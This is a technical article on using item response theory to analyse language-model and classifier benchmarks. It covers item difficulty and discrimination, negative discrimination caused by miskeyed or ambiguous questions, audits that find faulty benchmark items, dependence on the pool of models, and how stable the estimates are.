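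| Share of models that solved the question | MMLU questions | Average item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro questions | Average item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU-Pro questions discriminate better in every band, although the difference in the middle band could easily be chance and the top band has only two MMLU questions. The two datasets also had different model pools. A pool with a wider range of abilities produces higher correlations on the same questions, so the newer models may account for part of the gap. Running the same models on both datasets would show whether they do.

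The differences between bands may be more informative. The hardest questions discriminate far worse than the easiest, although the two bands should be about equally bad if guessing played no part and abilities were balanced around the middle of the difficulty range. Guessing explains some of this gap, because a larger share of the right answers to hard questions are lucky. It can't explain all of it on MMLU, where the models scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options on 144 questions. Attractive wrong answers and faulty answer keys are more likely causes on those questions.

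The same paper tests how much these values depend on the particular models. It expanded the MMLU-Pro pool to 122 models and drew 72 of them at random, with replacement, 1,000 times. On average, the resampled values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for difficulty (here the share of models that solved the question) and 0.97 for discrimination. Removing one developer's models at a time changed the values even less. For example, leaving out all 21 OpenAI models still gave a correlation of 0.988 for discrimination.

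These figures describe the ordering of a thousand questions, and the value for a single question is less certain. The 90% interval for discrimination was 0.23 wide on average, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with values from about 0.19 to 0.41. The 122 models also include the original 72, which raises the correlations. Neither test shows what would happen in a pool of much stronger or weaker models.

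Questions that discriminate well among language models may not discriminate well among people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) calculated item-rest correlations for reading-comprehension questions from language models' answers. Among questions for the same language level, the rank correlation between these values and discrimination among students was only 0.23.

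### High discrimination with little information

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed twelve models' answers to 41,871 examples from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four were deliberately weak. They trained two neural networks together to predict the answers. One network estimated each model's ability, and the other estimated each example's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling.

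| Average over the benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.0004 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.0004 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.0008 |
| TheoremQA | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.0013 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.0014 |

Ranking these five benchmarks by discrimination nearly reverses their ranking by information. The best models had abilities above 3, while few examples had a difficulty above 1. Such models are almost certain to answer an example of high discrimination and middling difficulty correctly, so it gives little information about them, as the last column of the table for the two invented examples shows.

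Zhou and colleagues selected 1,000 examples, either by discrimination or by Fisher information, and compared the resulting model rankings with a ranking based on human preferences. Without the weak models, agreement (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.90 for the examples chosen by Fisher information, 0.38 for those chosen by discrimination, and 0.24 for the full set. The examples chosen by discrimination separated the strong models from the weak ones but did not distinguish among the strong models, whose scores had a variance of zero to four decimal places.

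The values of tau are consistent with a comparison of just seven models, or 21 pairs, so 0.90 means that 20 pairs were in the same order and 0.24 means that 13 were. The estimates for single examples also rest on little data, since four values are inferred for each example from twelve right-or-wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the fit on random subsets of the examples, the discrimination estimates correlated at only 0.74 to 0.82 with those from the full fit, even though the twelve models were the same each time. A follow-up, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), averaged Fisher information over the uncertainty in the estimates. This average had a rank correlation with the original information of 0.28 at a fairly low ability and −0.40 at a fairly high one. Which examples count as informative can therefore depend on whether the analyst allows for estimation error.

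A word problem about converting lire to dollars has one of the steepest curves. One of the flattest, with a discrimination of 0.004, is for a HellaSwag question in which a girl is talking in her yard and the model must choose what she does next. The options include dropping a toy into a lake and cleaning leaves off the lawn with a squeegee. Nothing in the text favours any of them, so the question looks ambiguous.

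### Hard subjects that discriminate poorly

Sharma and colleagues fitted a 2PL model to the 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that at least one of their 29 models had solved. Engineering was the hardest subject, with a median difficulty of 1.65, and had the lowest median discrimination, 0.77. Computer science and AI had a median difficulty of about 0.10 and the highest discrimination, 2.63. Humanities and social science questions were about as easy as those in computer science and AI but discriminated less.

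Engineering had only 18 questions, and the 2PL has no guessing floor, so lucky guesses by weak models may have flattened the questions' curves. With so few models, 14% to 26% of the discrimination estimates were above 5, depending on the starting values of the fit, and Sharma and colleagues capped them at 5. They report that the ordering of the subjects at the extremes was stable. Engineering still had some use for comparing strong models despite its low discrimination, because 69% of its information was above ability 0, compared with 41% for mathematics, and only the two or three best models were in that range.

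The pattern is clearer in MMLU. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* covers all 14,042 MMLU questions and 6,544 model entries, the latter mostly from an archived leaderboard of older open models. For most entries, the data are the probabilities the model gave to the correct option for each question.

| Subject | Questions | Questions with zero slope | Average discrimination | Median difficulty |
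|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 5 | 1.93 | −0.94 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 62 | 1.87 | −0.90 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 667 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 58 | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 46 | 0.17 | 2.11 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 121 | 0.16 | 2.33 |

The formula in this study multiplies discrimination by 1.702, so the 0.16 for high school mathematics corresponds to a slope of 0.27 in the plain 2PL. An average model has a 35% chance of correctly answering a question with that slope and a difficulty of 2.33, not far above the 25% from blind guessing. Difficulty alone does not explain low discrimination, since professional law was of roughly average difficulty, yet 43% of its questions had a slope of zero. The fit did not allow negative slopes, so the zeros probably include questions on which stronger models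 did worse.

The study fitted each subject separately, with its own ability scale, so the low slopes in mathematics can't be explained by a single mathematical skill that a scale shared by all subjects would miss. The low slopes mean that results on the mathematics questions correlate weakly with one another. Noise and guessing would have that effect, but there is also a sign of a second ability. In high school mathematics, the strongest pattern in the correlations between questions accounts for 21% of the variance and the next strongest for 11%, compared with 64% and 5% in high school psychology. Noise spread over thousands of model entries would not produce a second pattern as large as the one in mathematics. That pattern could be a skill or a shared preference for certain options, and the study does not identify it.

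Mathematics questions can discriminate well between models, since MATH had the highest average discrimination of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed. MATH requires models to write their own answers, whereas most of the MMLU data come from the probabilities that models gave the options straight after the question. Older models that could not write out their working were probably close to guessing on many of the MMLU calculations.

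### Why difficulty becomes unstable at low discrimination

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* does not estimate difficulty directly. In the notation of the plain 2PL, it estimates the slope $a_j$ and an intercept $\beta_j$, with

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=a_j\theta_i+\beta_j,\qquad b_j=-\frac{\beta_j}{a_j}$$

The intercept fixes the chance of success at ability 0, and difficulty is the ability at which the line crosses zero. A nearly flat line crosses zero far from ability 0, and a small change in its slope moves the crossing a long way. With an intercept of −0.5, a model of ability 0 has a 38% chance of success. The difficulty is then 0.5 if the slope is 1, 5 if it is 0.1, and 10 if it is 0.05. Yet between abilities −2 and 2, the success curves for slopes 0.1 and 0.05 never differ by more than 3 percentage points, so the pool's answers provide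 little evidence for one over the other.

Estimation error also grows as the slope approaches zero. If the slope and intercept have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the difficulty is about 0.06 at a slope of 1 and about 2.5 at a slope of 0.1. A few questions with slopes near zero can dominate a subject's average difficulty, so the study reports medians and includes only questions with a positive slope. Difficulty is undefined when the slope is exactly zero, as it is for 3,697 MMLU questions (26% of the total). A slice by difficulty would have to leave these questions out, even though each has an error rate.

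## Negative discrimination: examples on which better models do worse

In the 2PL, discrimination can be negative. When it is, a model's chance of getting the example right falls as its ability rises.

| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, difficulty 1 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Discrimination −1, difficulty 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Discrimination −1, difficulty −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

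Difficulty is easy to misread when discrimination is negative. It is still the ability at which a model has an even chance of success, but now models below that ability are likely to succeed. Of the two negative examples in the table, the one with difficulty 1 is therefore easier for every model. Sorting a dataset by difficulty without checking the sign of discrimination puts such examples in the wrong place. Sorting by error rate avoids this problem.

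The 2PL weights right answers by discrimination, so a right answer to an example with negative discrimination lowers a model's estimated ability, while plain accuracy gives full credit for it. Lowering the estimate makes sense if the answer key is wrong, because the answer marked right is then a mistake, but if the key is correct, the 2PL penalises models for answering correctly.

Negative discrimination only means that an example's curve slopes in the opposite direction to most others. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination would leave all predictions unchanged, and analysts normally choose the signs that make most curves rise with ability.

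### What can make a success curve fall

The most obvious cause is a wrong answer key. Suppose that models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, that their chance of knowing the answer to a four-option question follows a curve with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and that they guess blindly when they don't know. With the correct key, success correlates with ability at about 0.47. If the key is wrong, only models that guess can match it. Scored success then falls from 25% among the weakest models to almost zero among the strongest, and the correlation is about −0.23. For a steeper fall, weak models must choose the keyed option more often than chance, perhaps because it is a common mistake that the question's author also made.

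The answer key is probably wrong if the strong models agree on a different option and an expert who hasn't seen their answers also picks it. Rescoring with the corrected key should then make the curve slope upwards.

An ambiguous question can produce the same pattern if the answer key is based on the obvious reading and only stronger models detect a second one. Rewording the question to exclude the second reading should lead the stronger models to give the keyed answer.

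Weaker models may also answer correctly by using a shortcut, such as picking the longest option when it happens to be correct, while somewhat better models attempt to solve the question and get it wrong. If a shortcut is the cause, the weaker models should fail a variant in which the longest option is wrong, and accuracy on the original question should rise again among models strong enough to solve it.

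It's also possible that the stronger models really are worse at something. For example, a model trained on more text might repeat a popular misconception more often. In that case, the answer key is correct, the wording is clear, and stronger models also do worse on new questions about the same misconception.

Finally, the slope may be negative by chance. The flat example from the previous section, with discrimination 0.5, has a true correlation with ability of 0.24. In a random pool of 12 models, its measured correlation would be negative about a quarter of the time, and in a pool of 100 models less than 1% of the time. If an analyst selects the most negative slopes from thousands of examples, some will be negative only by chance. Recomputing the slopes with new models would show which ones stay negative.

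Researchers seldom collect all this evidence. Most studies have people inspect the suspicious questions, which can reveal wrong answer keys or bad wording but provides little evidence about shortcuts or flaws that grow as models improve.

### An audit of SQuAD

*Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow et al., 2021) was an early test of whether negative discrimination points to bad questions. It used the responses of 161 systems to the 11,873 questions in the development set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark in which a system must either copy the answer from a passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain one. The paper fitted a 2PL model with an added ceiling for each question, and allowed negative discrimination in order to find bad questions.

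They then inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups: the most negative discrimination, discrimination closest to zero, the highest discrimination, the lowest difficulty, the highest difficulty, and questions on which the fitted formula predicted the systems' results badly. The annotators judged each question correct, correct but flawed, or wrong, and gave a reason, such as an incomplete answer or a misleading question.

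Rodriguez and colleagues report a "much higher rate" of flawed or wrong questions in two of the groups, those with negative discrimination and those that the formula predicted badly. Each group had ten questions, so a single judgement changes a group's rate by ten percentage points. Agreement among three of the authors was also low, at 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit therefore supports a link between strongly negative discrimination and faulty questions, but it can't give a reliable error rate, and it didn't cover questions with mildly negative values.

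The question with the lowest discrimination, −9.63, was "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" The official answer is "demand for higher quality housing". According to the fitted curve, a system 0.3 units below the question's difficulty had a 58% chance of matching that answer, and a system 0.3 units above it had a 3% chance. The passage says that the number of quality rental units fell as demand for better housing rose. It doesn't say that demand for rentals fell, so a careful reader could call the question unanswerable. Weaker systems probably matched the words "demand" and "decrease" to the nearest phrase. If so, the negative discrimination came from both a faulty question and a shortcut.

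Another negative question had the opposite fault, since the key called it unanswerable although the passage answered it.

Some faulty questions don't have negative discrimination. One asks for two types of Turing machines, and the official answer lists two of the six types in the passage. No system matched that answer, so the responses contain no information about the slope. The fit still gave the question a discrimination of 3.24, which must come largely from the model's prior assumptions. A search for negative discrimination would miss this question, but a search for questions that every system got wrong would find it.

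### Using correlations to find faulty questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* looks for the same kind of signal without fitting an IRT model. It uses each question's correlation with the total score and two measures of its correlation with the other questions. One is the average tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right-or-wrong answer as showing whether a hidden, normally distributed variable is above a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden variables.

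These correlations should not be negative. Under local independence, the covariance between answers to questions $j$ and $k$ across the pool is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j,Y_k)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta),P_k(\theta)\big)$$

and two quantities that both rise with $\theta$ cannot have a negative covariance. The paper derives this from the 1PL, but the argument needs only rising curves, so it also holds for a 2PL with positive discriminations. A reliably negative correlation means that a curve falls, that more than one ability is involved, or that local independence fails.

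The answers came from HELM, a public collection of language-model results, with between 40 and 91 models per benchmark. For each of nine benchmarks, reviewers examined the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai ones. The share of examined questions that were faulty reached 84% (42 of 50) on one benchmark, the highest of the nine.

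That percentage should be compared with the share of faulty questions in a random sample, which would be about 30% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. *Fantastic Bugs* also counts grading faults, and under this wider definition about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty. Of those, 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The three signals did find the 88 known invalid questions with less inspection than two simpler measures of disagreement among models.

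One of the grading faults was in a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost the point. In ThaiExam, text-recognition software apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option from a question about the number of nouns in a passage.

One slang prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about actual birds and avoided the ethnic stereotype. Their weaker understanding led to a higher safety score, even though the key had no error.

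Such faults can change rankings. *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the earlier revision and the second-highest after it. The method works better with more models from more developers, and the paper recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### When models agree against the key

A different approach is to look for questions on which models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in a preprint of 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

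The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could resolve, and they could not resolve another six. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already covered 34 of these questions, and the other 29 errors were new. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

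This method uses unanimity among strong models to find miskeyed questions. Discrimination can't be measured on these 69 questions because all twelve models scored zero on each, and a constant score has no defined correlation. If weaker models were added, some would presumably pick the keyed option, and accuracy would then fall as ability rises.

The unanimity test also missed 60% of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, because the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. Some of the missed questions may be hard enough to split the models, and models may have memorised the wrong keys to others. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, and suggests that models which reproduce the official answer to an erroneous question may have seen it in training. One such model is enough to break unanimity.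 If strong models memorise more keys, memorisation would also flatten a falling curve and hide the fault from a discrimination test.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a wrong label when there are few models or when they make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every readable answer was the same wrong option. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling the answers across questions. The paper therefore treats the 134 questions only as candidates for review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives a similar warning after checking three disputed science questions by hand and finding independent support for a wrong label in only one.

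*From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models had missed the keyed answer and at least eight had agreed on another one. Objections to the key survived the second review on 59 of these questions (63%), and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer on 45. An AI auditor may share the tested models' mistakes, so these figures could be too high.

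The same audit covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Objections survived on 60 of them, of which 39 were ambiguous or flawed and four had plainly wrong answer keys. Disagreement among strong models is thus more often a sign of an ambiguous or flawed question than of a wrong key. Removing all 125 questions with surviving objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and broke one tie, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. This differs from the GSM8K case, probably because the faults lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount.

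Even a plain error rate can help to find bad questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. It calls a question disputed if at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. By this standard, 13% of all questions were disputed, but so were 53% of those that every model failed. An analyst needs no IRT for that fourfold increase. An error rate wouldn't pick out the SQuAD question about rentals, however, because 47% of systems matched its official answer. It was suspicious only because the stronger systems were the ones that didn't. (Other methods look for label errors in a model's loss or confidence.)

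### Images with correct labels

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) studied falling curves in image classifiers and tried to exclude label errors. For each image, they drew an accuracy profile, which plots the chance that a classifier gets that image right against the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set. To get classifiers of different accuracy, they trained the same kind of network for different lengths of time. The profile resembles a success curve, but it uses accuracy instead of an inferred ability and can have any shape.

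They sort images into four kinds. An image is non-monotone if the drops in its profile add up to more than 0.1. Otherwise, it is easy if its profile is closest to a constant 1, hard if it is closest to a constant 0, and compatible if it is closest to the diagonal, where the chance of success equals overall accuracy. A non-monotone image need not have negative discrimination, since its profile may dip and then recover. Random dips also add to the total, so a profile estimated from few training runs can cross the threshold by chance.

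Some non-monotone images have ambiguous labels. One, labelled "Dalmatian", shows a Dalmatian with a football. Only the better networks recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to predict the label. Another image clearly shows corn cobs, but at low resolution they look like honeycomb, and weak networks classify them that way. Somewhat better networks seem to rule out honeycomb without settling on corn, so uncertainty rises before it falls as networks improve.

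Such images are exceptions to a common pattern. Classifiers that are more accurate on the original test set are usually also more accurate on new data, and a plot of the two accuracies is close to a straight line after a rescaling based on the bell curve. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Kaplun and colleagues reproduced it with ImageNet, a large image collection, and a newer test set for the same categories. It held even when they scored only the pictures of dogs.

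If every example's profile rises, the average over any collection of examples rises too. The average still rises if only a few profiles fall. If one example in ten fell by 20 points while the rest rose by 20, the average would rise by 16. A whole dataset's average falls only if the falling profiles outweigh the rising ones.

Kaplun and colleagues built a dataset of examples on which better models do worse, called CIFAR-10-Neg. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CINIC-10 is another dataset with the same classes.

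1. They took the CINIC-10 test images and kept only those that a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, classified correctly after further training on CIFAR-10. This was meant to remove wrong and ambiguous labels.
2. They trained several networks of a standard type, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each remaining image's profile fell.
3. They kept the 100 images with the largest falls in each class, 1,000 in all.

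As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by nearly 20 points. The way the examples were selected partly guarantees this result for ResNet-18. But DenseNet-121, a different type of network that was not used in the selection, showed the same fall.

The CLIP filter makes label errors an unlikely explanation. A wrong label could pass only if CLIP made the same mistake, which probably doesn't happen often enough to produce a 20-point fall. Kaplun and colleagues call the filter a heuristic, and a human check of the 1,000 labels would be stronger evidence. Still, the result shows that negative discrimination doesn't always come from annotation errors.

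The cause of the fall is less clear. Networks pretrained on ImageNet do better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rises, and so do versions of CLIP. The ImageNet networks are the better evidence, because the filter guarantees that the fully trained CLIP scores 100%. The images are therefore learnable, and the problem lies in how networks learn from CIFAR-10 alone. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 may rely early in training on simple cues that happen to suit these images and later stop using them, or they may learn a pattern that helps on most other images but is misleading on these. The profiles fit both explanations, but altering the suspected cues in the images could distinguish between them.

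The result also conflicts with some theories of learning. Kaplun and colleagues prove that accuracy on every example must rise under a simple model of skill and difficulty, and under Bayesian inference with correct prior assumptions. Real networks trained from scratch violate this prediction. Pretraining removes nearly all of the violations, so falling profiles may become rarer as training methods improve. But the better models in this experiment are mostly networks that have trained for longer, and the experiment provides little evidence about comparisons between different language models.

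### An imbalanced medical dataset

Class imbalance may also produce negative discrimination without any wrong labels. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, fitted a 3PL to each of 60 datasets of tabular data. Average discrimination was negative in five of them, including ilpd (−1.81), which contains records of 416 liver patients and 167 other people.

Cardoso and colleagues also scored two artificial classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. The score is the number of right answers that the fit predicts from a classifier's estimated ability. On ilpd, the always-wrong classifier scored higher. The average guessing floor was practically zero, so the arithmetic of the 2PL applies, and a classifier's estimated ability increases with the sum of the discriminations of the examples it gets right. On ilpd that sum is negative for the always-right classifier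 and zero for the always-wrong one, so the fit assigns the higher ability to the always-wrong one. After Cardoso and colleagues removed the examples with negative discrimination, the always-right classifier scored higher.

They suggest that the imbalance may be one cause. This could happen because a classifier that calls everyone a liver patient is right 71% of the time. A classifier that gets 65% of each group right has lower overall accuracy, but it solves most of the examples in the smaller group, while the first classifier fails them all. If the pool contains many classifiers of the first kind, success on the smaller group will correlate with low overall accuracy. The study's classifiers included 120 neural networks with depths from 1 to 120, and very deep networks of simple design are hard to train and may well end up always predicting the majority class.

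Across the 60 datasets, however, the correlation between the majority class's share and average discrimination was only 0.05, so imbalance alone doesn't usually have this effect. Cardoso and colleagues did not test the explanation on ilpd. A direct test would be to average discrimination separately for the two groups. If the explanation is right, the negative values should belong almost entirely to the people without liver disease.

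## How far the scores depend on the models used

The proposed explanation for the liver records holds only if many classifiers in the pool label everyone a liver patient. With other classifiers, the same records might have positive discrimination. An example's difficulty and discrimination always depend on the pool of models, and part of that dependence is harmless.

Some of the scores' dependence on the pool of models is harmless because it only reflects a change of units. Analysts usually set the pool's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so the scale changes with the pool. Suppose an example has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 in one pool, and a later pool has stronger, more similar models, with a mean ability of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first pool's scale. On the later pool's scale, the same example has difficulty −2 and discrimination 1.

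| | First pool | Later pool |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, on the pool's own scale | 1 | −2 |
| Discrimination, on the pool's own scale | 2 | 1 |
| Error rate | 78% | 16% |
| Correlation between success and ability | 0.54 | 0.32 |

All four numbers change, although any given model has the same chance of success as before. If the later pool has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on the first scale, the IRT values convert as follows:

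$$b'=\frac{b-m}{s},\qquad a'=s\,a$$

An analyst can estimate $m$ and $s$ from models or examples that both fits share. Being able to convert scores between fits is an advantage of IRT over slicing by error rate, because error rates can't be converted without a fitted curve.

The conversion assumes that each example has a single success curve that holds in both pools. This assumption fails if different families of models succeed on different examples. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* plotted ability against average probability of the correct option for high school government and politics, and the models fell into separate curved bands. Most models in the upper band were derived from Mistral models. Models in this band had higher estimated abilities than others with the same average, so they must have done relatively well on the questions with high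 discrimination. A pool with few such models might give those questions different slopes.

On agent benchmarks, each row of the response matrix is a run that pairs a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. A task with high discrimination in this pool may therefore separate runs by the quality of their scaffolds as well as their models.

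### How benchmark data differ from school tests

Benchmarks have far more examples than models, unlike large school tests, which have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had only twelve models for 41,871 examples.

The shortage of models makes estimates of difficulty and discrimination less precise, and affects estimates of ability less. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* simulates 100 examples with between 25 and 1,000 models. From 100 models upwards, the standard errors of difficulty and discrimination fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. The standard errors of the abilities fell in the same way with the number of examples. A benchmark with thousands of examples and thirty models can therefore measure abilities fairly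 precisely even though its discrimination estimates are imprecise.

Asking the same model again adds little independent information. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

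Recording the probability that a model gives to the correct option helps more than recording only whether its answer was right. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the example values slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. This assumes that both kinds of record have the same expected value, which may not hold in practice. For 22 models with both kinds of record on MMLU, the average probability was systematically lower than the accuracy.

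Abilities may also bunch together, for example when a pool contains a few leading models and many small ones. Suppose that all the weak models have ability −1, all the strong ones have ability 1, and only the strong ones answer an example correctly, without exception. With a discrimination of 10, any difficulty between −0.5 and 0.5 gives every observed answer a probability above 99%. The likelihood keeps rising as discrimination increases, so discrimination has no finite estimate, and the difficulty could be almost anywhere between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing one model from each interval of a ranking and adding a few from both ends.

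Models from one developer are often not independent, since they may share training data or derive from the same earlier model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on MMLU, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers.

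Not all of this agreement harms an IRT fit. If one wrong option tempts every model, the question is simply hard, and its difficulty accounts for that. The harm comes from extra agreement among relatives. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations between the right-or-wrong answers of 17 vision-language models, averaging 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. It puts the 17 models at fewer than three independent ones, but that count includes the agreement that difficulty explains. If difficulty explains all of the 0.53, the remaining correlation within a family is $(0.67-0.53)/(1-0.53)$, or about 0.30. A standard formula values $n$ models with average correlation $\rho$ at

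$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses this approach to value five models' combined answers at about 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.30, a family of five would be worth about 2.3. Family effects aren't universal, however, and the study of rough estimates found no clear difference between relatives and other models.

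### Testing the estimates by simulation

Jiang and colleagues studied in July 2026 how well IRT works under such conditions. They took example values and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and tried to recover the known values. They compared four estimation tools:

- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples from the Bayesian posterior distribution
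- variational inference, which approximates that distribution with a simpler one
- a pair of neural networks of the kind that Zhou and colleagues used

Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical tools could be infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

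Thirty models are too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of single examples reliably. According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues found that pools of that size gave poor estimates of both.

Model rankings from the scalable tools could also be unreliable in small or non-normal pools. But errors in the example values generally affect rankings less, because each ability estimate draws on hundreds or thousands of answers. On SWE-bench Verified, ability estimates from the 1PL and the 2PL correlated at 0.995, so ignoring differences in discrimination hardly changed them. That pool was large and varied, with runs that solved from 0.4% to 79% of the tasks.

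Jiang and colleagues advise analysts to check their own case by simulation. The analyst treats the fitted values as true, generates a new response matrix with the same number of models, refits, and compares the new values with the old. Bulut ran a similar check on simulated leaderboards with about 27 or 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96. The warning about thirty models still stands, because Bulut's formula has no slopes to estimate and the simulated difficulties were widely spread. Simulations can also make the estimates look more accurate than they are, since simulated answers follow the assumed formula exactly.

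### Why extreme values shrink on fresh data

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the UK AI Security Institute's study of eight safety benchmarks, covered up to 192 models and 5,067 usable examples. That is a large pool of models for the field, but fits without priors were still unstable. To measure the instability, the study split the models at random into two halves and fitted a 2PL to each. It picked the 25 examples with the highest discrimination in the first half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The table gives averages over ten splits for two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests.

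| Discrimination retained by the top 25 | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 examples) | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench (296 examples) | 38% | 76% |

The study used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the intercept. The first in effect subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood,

$$\frac{(\log a_j-\mu)^2}{2\omega^2}$$

which grows as the slope moves away from a typical value $e^{\mu}$, and $\omega$ sets how strict the penalty is. If the answers determine a slope well, the penalty changes little. If an example splits the pool perfectly, the penalty stops the slope from growing without limit. A log-normal prior also rules out negative slopes, so these fits can't reveal negative discrimination.

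The top values shrink because of how the analyst picks them. An estimated discrimination is the true value plus an error, and the examples at the top of a long list tend to be those with large positive errors. A second group of models brings new errors, which are about as likely to be negative as positive. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, an example with estimate $\hat a$ has an expected true value of

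$$\bar a+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat a-\bar a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average discrimination, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma$ that of the errors. With $\bar a=1$, $\tau=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.4$, an estimate of 2 corresponds to an expected true value of 1.36. Four times as many models would halve $\sigma$ and raise the expected value to 1.69.

The most negative discriminations and the highest error rates move back towards the average for the same reason. The shift is usually smaller for error rates, because a proportion is easier to estimate than a slope.

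Priors can raise the percentages in the table without picking better examples. Suppose an example has a true slope of 3. If the first fit estimates the slope at 10 and the second at 3, the example retains 30% of the first estimate. If a prior reduces the first estimate to 4, the example retains 75%.

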